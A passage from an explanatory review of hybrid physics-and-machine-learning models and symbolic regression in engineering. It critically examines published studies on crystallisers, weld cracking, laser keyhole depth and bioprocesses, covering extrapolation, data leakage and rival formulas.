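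The crystalliser's corrections have the same ambiguity. Doubling the correction factor and halving k leaves every prediction unchanged, so the fitted k should not be read as a property of the tank. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs, or measuring under several operating conditions, to separate the constants from the discrepancy. The seven dissimilar batches partly follow this recommendation, which may be why such a simple factor carried over from one batch to the next.

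### When more freedom helped

In a test on mirrors for chip-making machines, the more flexible method was more accurate outside the training range. These mirrors consist of many thin layers and lose reflectance when heat makes the layers mix. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) had 100 measurements. They trained on those taken at up to 400 degrees and predicted the hotter ones, up to 500. This split was stricter than the crystalliser's because every test point lay outside the training range. Li and Xiong's method had an RMSE of 0.0109, compared with 0.0276 for a simpler version of it and 0.0303 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method.

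Both of Li and Xiong's versions describe how the simulator's error changes as its two material constants change. The simpler one assumes a straight-line change and the flexible one allows a curve. The curved term helps to find better constants, but it is zero at the true constants, which are the ones used for prediction, so it never enters the forecast directly. The correction that does enter the forecast has the same form in both versions, and both assume that it averages zero over each of two temperature bands.

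Li and Xiong conclude that recovering the physical constants is the key to extrapolation. The imaginary machine shows that this holds only if the simulator's remaining error stays small outside the data. They also did not test the simplest alternative, the simulator with two fitted constants and no correction, and they altered the measurements before publication to protect a company's secrets.

In other comparisons, adding structure improved predictions, up to a point. *Cell culture process dynamics and metabolic flux distributions using hybrid models* (Kailasanathan, Sivaram and Mansouri, 2025) compares five models of hamster cell cultures, each adding a piece of process knowledge to the one before. The study used 33 shake-flask runs and held out five. The pure network had the largest mean squared error, about 6.4 × 10⁻³. Having the network predict rates of change lowered the error to 5.5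 × 10⁻³, and writing out the feeds in a mass balance lowered it to 5.0 × 10⁻³. Making every rate proportional to the number of living cells halved it to 2.5 × 10⁻³, but splitting cell growth and cell death into separate rates raised it to 3.5 × 10⁻³.

Kailasanathan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between built-in knowledge and generality. But in their published equations the two rates affect the living cells only through their difference, so the last step gave the network an extra output without constraining it further. The rise may therefore come from the added freedom, or from chance, since there were only five test runs. They did not test extrapolation.

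A penalty gives the network an intermediate amount of freedom, letting it depart from a formula that is slightly wrong. In *Modeling Batch Crystallization Under Uncertainty Using Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, Nai, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 batches of paracetamol crystallising as they cooled, and shifted the solubility curve by 10 per cent so that the physics in the training objective no longer matched the data. A moderate penalty still cut the test error more than tenfold compared with a network trained on data alone. A heavy penalty raised the error again, because it forced the network towards the wrong curve. The test batches came from the same ranges as the training batches, so the study tests only interpolation. The network also had 60 noise-free training runs, which the Danish team did not have.

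The flexible network of Almanasreh and colleagues did well on a polymer batch at an untried temperature, but their simulated batches had none of the disturbances that make real batches differ. In the crystalliser, foaming and the operator's adjustments cause differences that temperature and water content don't explain. A flexible correction can fit those differences in six batches and then apply them to a seventh where they don't occur.

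The polynomial hybrid had four times the loss of the mechanistic model it was meant to improve. This qualifies the common advice, given by Sharma and Liu (2021) in *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling Chemical Processes*, to prefer hybrids to standalone networks for process development because hybrids extrapolate better. Where the learned part goes matters as much as whether there is one. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) distinguishes serial hybrids, where the learned part feeds a quantity into the equations, from parallel ones, where it corrects their final output. If the equations have the wrong form, a serial hybrid should not be expected to beat them, but a parallel one can learn the remaining error. In a polymerisation example from Sharma and Liu, the mechanistic model ignored the gel effect, and three networks trained on process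 data predicted the resulting errors in conversion and chain length. Such a correction needs good data from the region where the effect sets in.

More data would allow the correction more freedom, but data are expensive. In *Hybrid modeling for the simulation of chromatography processes*, Geremia, Marella and colleagues tried several hybrid structures for an antibody purification step. The hybrids consistently beat the mechanistic model, but the researchers call the shortage of data a critical issue for using hybrids.

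The model could also keep learning as the plant runs. In *Implementation of real-time incremental learning for ensemble hybrid model prediction*, Jul-Rasmussen, Stevnsborg and colleagues did this for a pilot column that bubbles air through liquid. The updated hybrids beat the fixed one both inside and outside the training range. Villumsen and colleagues suggest updating the crystalliser model too, or giving the operator a range of times instead of a single one.

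## Learning a readable formula instead of a network

The crystalliser's steadiest model used a one-line correction, but the engineers had to choose its form themselves. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) explains that ordinary regression fits the constants in a formula somebody has already written, whereas symbolic regression uses software to search for the formula too. An engineer can read the resulting equation, which might satisfy an auditor who wants reasons for a prediction.

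### How the search works

The usual method, genetic programming, imitates evolution. A program writes hundreds of random formulas from variables, constants and operations such as + and exp, fits the constants, and scores each formula on its error and its length. It keeps the better ones and makes new formulas by swapping pieces between them and changing parts at random. After many generations, it lists the most accurate formula it has found for each length. Extra length nearly always reduces the error on the training data, so someone has to decide how much is worthwhile.

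The cooling part shows why this is hard. Its true curve is T = 20 + 180·exp(−0.1t). The formula T = −89 + 4457/(t + 15.4) also fits the three readings to within rounding and is half a degree off at 7.5 minutes, but it predicts 9 °C at minute 30, which is below the room temperature of 20 °C. A preference for short formulas would favour this false formula if length is the number of constants, variables and operations, because it has seven and the true formula has eight.

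Physical rules can remove such candidates. A rule on limits would reject any formula whose predictions drop below room temperature, and the monotonicity rules from press hardening also apply. A rule on units forbids adding a time to a temperature, but it would not catch this formula because its fitted constants can have units. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) notes that unconstrained formulas often give extreme predictions outside the training range, and that shape constraints reduce this problem.

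*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats a low error outside the training range as practical evidence that the search has found the true formula. The strength of this evidence depends on how far outside the range the test goes. For example, the false cooling formula is less than 3 degrees off at minute 15.

### Thirty-two welds

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used symbolic regression to predict cracks in repaired aircraft-engine castings. A welder fills a flaw in the nickel alloy with metal from a wire, and the weld sometimes cracks while it is still hot. The team made 32 test welds and recorded whether each cracked. They described each weld by nine quantities: current, duration of each pass, plate thickness, weld depth, weld area, preheating temperature, temperature between passes, time to cool to 500 °C, and wire diameter.

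Thirty-two welds are very few for nine inputs, so they generated about 1,000 altered copies of each weld. They added random noise to every quantity, then applied rules such as "thicker wire needs more current" and "a weld can't be deeper than the plate". Each copy kept the original's label, cracked or not cracked.

This assumes that the added noise never turns a sound weld into a cracked one. The assumption is mild for current, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 A in a range of 50 to 100 A. It is drastic for cooling time, where the standard deviation is 5 seconds in a permitted range of 3 to 15 seconds. The copies of a weld that cooled in 9 seconds are spread across that entire range but all have the same outcome, so they can only push the search towards ignoring cooling time.

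The team also wrote the building blocks. They combined the nine quantities into six terms from textbook formulas and experience, each raised to an adjustable power, and the search decided how to join them. It settled on

index = K × (heat input × heat accumulation + depth ratio × wire term + thermal stress × cooling rate)

where the depth ratio is weld depth over plate thickness. The model predicts a crack when the index exceeds 0.6. So the data supplied the arrangement of six ready-made terms and ten fitted constants, and behind the 32,000 rows there are still only 32 observed outcomes.

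The formula's reported accuracy of 88 per cent is the average of its accuracy on a validation set and its accuracy on the 32 real welds. The search chose the formula by maximising this average, so no real welds remained for an independent test.

For comparison, a neural network trained on the real welds alone reached 76 per cent accuracy. Another reached 97 per cent after training on the real welds, the copies and 32,000 more rows labelled by the formula. Zhang and colleagues gave each real weld five times the weight of a generated row, but the real welds still made up only 0.25 per cent of the total weight. On any test row that the formula labelled, accuracy measures only agreement with the formula. They report no network trained on the real welds and copies without the formula-labelled rows, so the formula's contribution is unclear.

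The tests also stayed within the training range, because the program clipped every generated row to the usual operating limits. A fairer test would have been to set aside one real weld and all its copies, fit the formula to the rest, and repeat this 32 times, much as the Danish team did with its seven batches.

### Putting numbers into the formula

Zhang and colleagues interpret the equation as showing that thermal, geometric and metallurgical mechanisms jointly drive cracking. Their published constants don't support this. The exponent on heat input is 0.000426, and any ordinary number raised to so small a power is almost exactly 1 (a million gives 1.006). The thermal-stress term multiplies temperature differences of around 1,300 degrees by constants of two or three billionths, then raises the result to the power 4.3. Its product with the cooling rate is about 10⁻²². Without these idle parts,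 the formula is

index ≈ 0.052 × [T^0.36 + (depth / thickness)^2.2 / wire^1.9]

where T is the temperature between passes plus the rise from the new heat, in °C, and the wire diameter is in millimetres. Weld area, preheating temperature and cooling time have dropped out. (The paper also gives 0.1 to 3 as the search range for the exponents, and both 0.000426 and 4.3 fall outside it, so its account of the fitting is incomplete.)

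The second part adds at most 0.08 to the index, even for the thinnest permitted wire and a weld through the whole plate. The model is therefore close to a temperature limit. It predicts a crack above roughly 840 °C for a shallow weld, and above roughly 570 °C in that extreme case. This may be good advice to a welder, but the paper doesn't compare the model with the obvious alternative, a single temperature limit fitted to the 32 welds.

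The formula's readability helped here, because anyone with a calculator can find all this, which would be much harder with the network. But an auditor who read the equation without doing the arithmetic would see three mechanisms.

### Seven settings, one number

The weld formula adds a power of a temperature to a power of a length. The team argues that a crack index doesn't need consistent units, but without them the constants hold only for degrees Celsius and millimetres, and an engineer can't tell from the formula how to adapt it to another alloy. Work on laser melting shows that enforcing consistent units can make a formula much more useful.

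A strong enough laser boils the metal, and the recoil of the vapour pushes the liquid down, forming a narrow hole called a keyhole. Unstable keyholes leave bubbles in the part. Xie, Samaei and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven discovery of dimensionless numbers and governing laws from scarce measurements*, collected 90 X-ray measurements of keyhole depth in a titanium alloy, an aluminium alloy and a stainless steel. They divided the depth by the beam radius to get a number without units, and looked for how this ratio depends on seven quantities. The table gives the exponent of each basic unit in each quantity.

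| Quantity | kg | m | s | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed laser power, ηP | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Scan speed, V | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Beam radius, r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermal diffusivity, α | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Density, ρ | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat capacity, c | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Melting point minus room temperature, ΔT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the seven quantities are multiplied together, each with its own exponent, the units cancel only if every column, weighted by the exponents, adds up to zero. This gives four equations for seven exponents, so there are three independent groups, which is the number of quantities minus the number of basic units, as the Buckingham π theorem states. If the power has exponent 1, the kilogram column requires density to have exponent −1, and the kelvin column requires c and ΔT to share an exponent. Setting that exponent to −1 puts ρcΔT, the heat that brings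 a cubic metre to its melting point, in the denominator. Only the exponent of the diffusivity is then free, and it determines the exponents of speed and radius.

Units alone don't determine that last exponent, so it has to be fitted to the measurements. R² is the share of the variation in depth that a fitted curve explains.

| Exponent of α | Group | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | ηP / (ρcΔT · α^½ V^½ r^1.5) | 0.98 |
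| 0 | ηP / (ρcΔT · V r²) | below 0.80 |
| +½ | ηP α^½ / (ρcΔT · V^1.5 r^2.5) | 0.64 |

The best group, divided by π, is the Keyhole number Ke. It compares the heat the beam delivers while crossing a spot with the heat needed to melt the layer that warms up in that time. Gan, Kafka and colleagues (2021), in *Universal scaling laws of keyhole stability and porosity in 3D printing*, had already derived Ke from simplified heat-transfer theory. They found the keyhole depth, measured in beam radii, follows 0.4(Ke − 1.4) for all three metals at laser powers of 100 to 520 W. By this law, a beam twice as wide needs 2.8 times the absorbed power to make a keyhole of the same proportions.

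Xie and colleagues report that their method predicted metals withheld from training better than several popular machine-learning methods, all of which did poorly. This is probably because a new metal's density and melting point can fall outside the training range while its Keyhole number falls inside it, so the formula interpolates where an ordinary network extrapolates. Rosenthal's formula made copper an easier test for the heat-equation network in a similar way. The data are real measurements, not simulations. The paper states that the law holds for a settled melt pool but fails where the laser starts, stops or turns.

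One group isn't always enough to predict an outcome. For the porosity of 93 printed parts, which depends on nine quantities, no single group gave an R² above 0.5, but the best pair gave 0.95.

### Rival formulas for the same keyholes

A year before the straight-line law, largely the same team had published a different one. Gan, Kafka and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering universal scaling laws in 3D printing of metals with genetic programming*, trained on titanium and tested on aluminium and steel. From 5,000 candidates they chose

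depth in beam diameters = 5.12 − 5.07·exp(−Ke₂₀₂₀)

with a Keyhole number defined differently. For the six aluminium runs they list, the formula is within 0.4 diameters of the measured depth, so it carried over to a new metal quite well. It had some help. The team measured the minimum power that produces a keyhole for each metal and beam size, and calculated the absorbed power from the measured depth, so the input already contained part of the answer.

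The 2020 number and the 2021 law are both easy to read, but they conflict on how the process works. Conductivity cancels out of the 2020 number, which implies that it doesn't affect the depth. In the 2021 law, conductivity does affect the depth, through the diffusivity. At constant absorbed power, doubling the scan speed halves the 2020 number (if the threshold power stays the same) but reduces the 2021 number by only 29 per cent.

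The two formulas also diverge outside the data. If the absorbed power doubles for a keyhole 5 diameters deep, the straight line predicts a depth of 10.3 diameters, while the 2020 curve can never exceed 5.12. Gan and colleagues expected their curve to become linear eventually, but the formula doesn't include that change. The straight line looks better. *AI Buckingham* (2026), which sets the same seven-variable problem for AI agents, lists depths up to 12.8. If those are beam radii, as in the other studies, the deepest is 6.4 diameters, which is above the curve's limit.

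Choosing between formulas that fit almost equally well is harder. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, replaced Ke with Ke/(1 + Ke·X), where X depends on the beam radius and on the metal's diffusivity, heat capacity and melting point. R² rose from 0.977 to 0.982, a small improvement for an additional group, with the clearest gain for aluminium. They acknowledge that selecting among candidates still sometimes relies on physical intuition. Xie and colleagues found that adding one more quantity to the list, such as the latent heat of melting, produced several new groups that fitted as well as Ke, and concluded that choosing between them would require further experiments. Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Dimensionless learning based on information*, propose ranking groups by how much information they share with the output. This avoids favouring a group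 merely because it suits polynomials, but no ranking can show what happens at settings that nobody has measured.

Readable formulas can also contain misprints. Xie and colleagues give their own line as 0.12Ke − 0.30, beside a definition of Ke that includes π. With the π, the line predicts keyholes about a third as deep as the 2021 line does, and without it the two nearly agree. A quick check of the formula's limits shows that the 2021 porosity law, as printed, never drops below 4.5 per cent, whereas the 2020 version could reach 0.5 per cent. The process aims for nearly solid parts, so one of the 2021 constants is probably wrong.

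### Experiments that separate the candidates

In *Interpretable‐AI‐Based Model Structural Transfer Learning to Accelerate Bioprocess Model Construction*, Rogers, Vega‐Ramon and colleagues (2025) tackled the problem of rival formulas on a simulated yeast culture that makes the pigment astaxanthin. They started from the balance equations of a related strain and added network corrections wherever a term might be wrong. They then removed the corrections that hardly varied and replaced the rest with formulas of at most seven parts.

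With three noisy batches, wrong formulas often fitted well. In the true model, product disappears at a rate proportional to the square of the cell mass. In one run, the search instead found a gain in product proportional to the remaining sugar. Because the yeast turns sugar into cells, cell mass and remaining sugar nearly determine each other, so the wrong formula could still fit. A reader would have concluded from it that the culture made product by a route that doesn't exist.

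The team then simulated the leading candidates, found the starting amounts of cells and sugar at which their predictions differed most, and used those for the next experiment. Over ten repetitions, the average prediction error fell from 11.2 per cent to 5.3 per cent after 13 of these experiments. By the fourth round, all ten runs had the correct structure and eight had errors of about 6 per cent. With much vaguer starting equations, this took seven rounds. Choosing experiments this way tests a formula better than random new batches do, because it looks for conditions where a wrong formula will fail. The test was still easy, because the simulated culture obeyed a formula short enough for the search to write, and a real culture may not.

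A physical rule could replace some of the experiments. Early in a batch, growth dominates and the other processes hardly matter, so the team added a penalty that pushed the corrections for those processes towards zero at the start. With this rule and the more detailed starting equations, and without further experiments, the search reliably found the loss of product that those equations left out.
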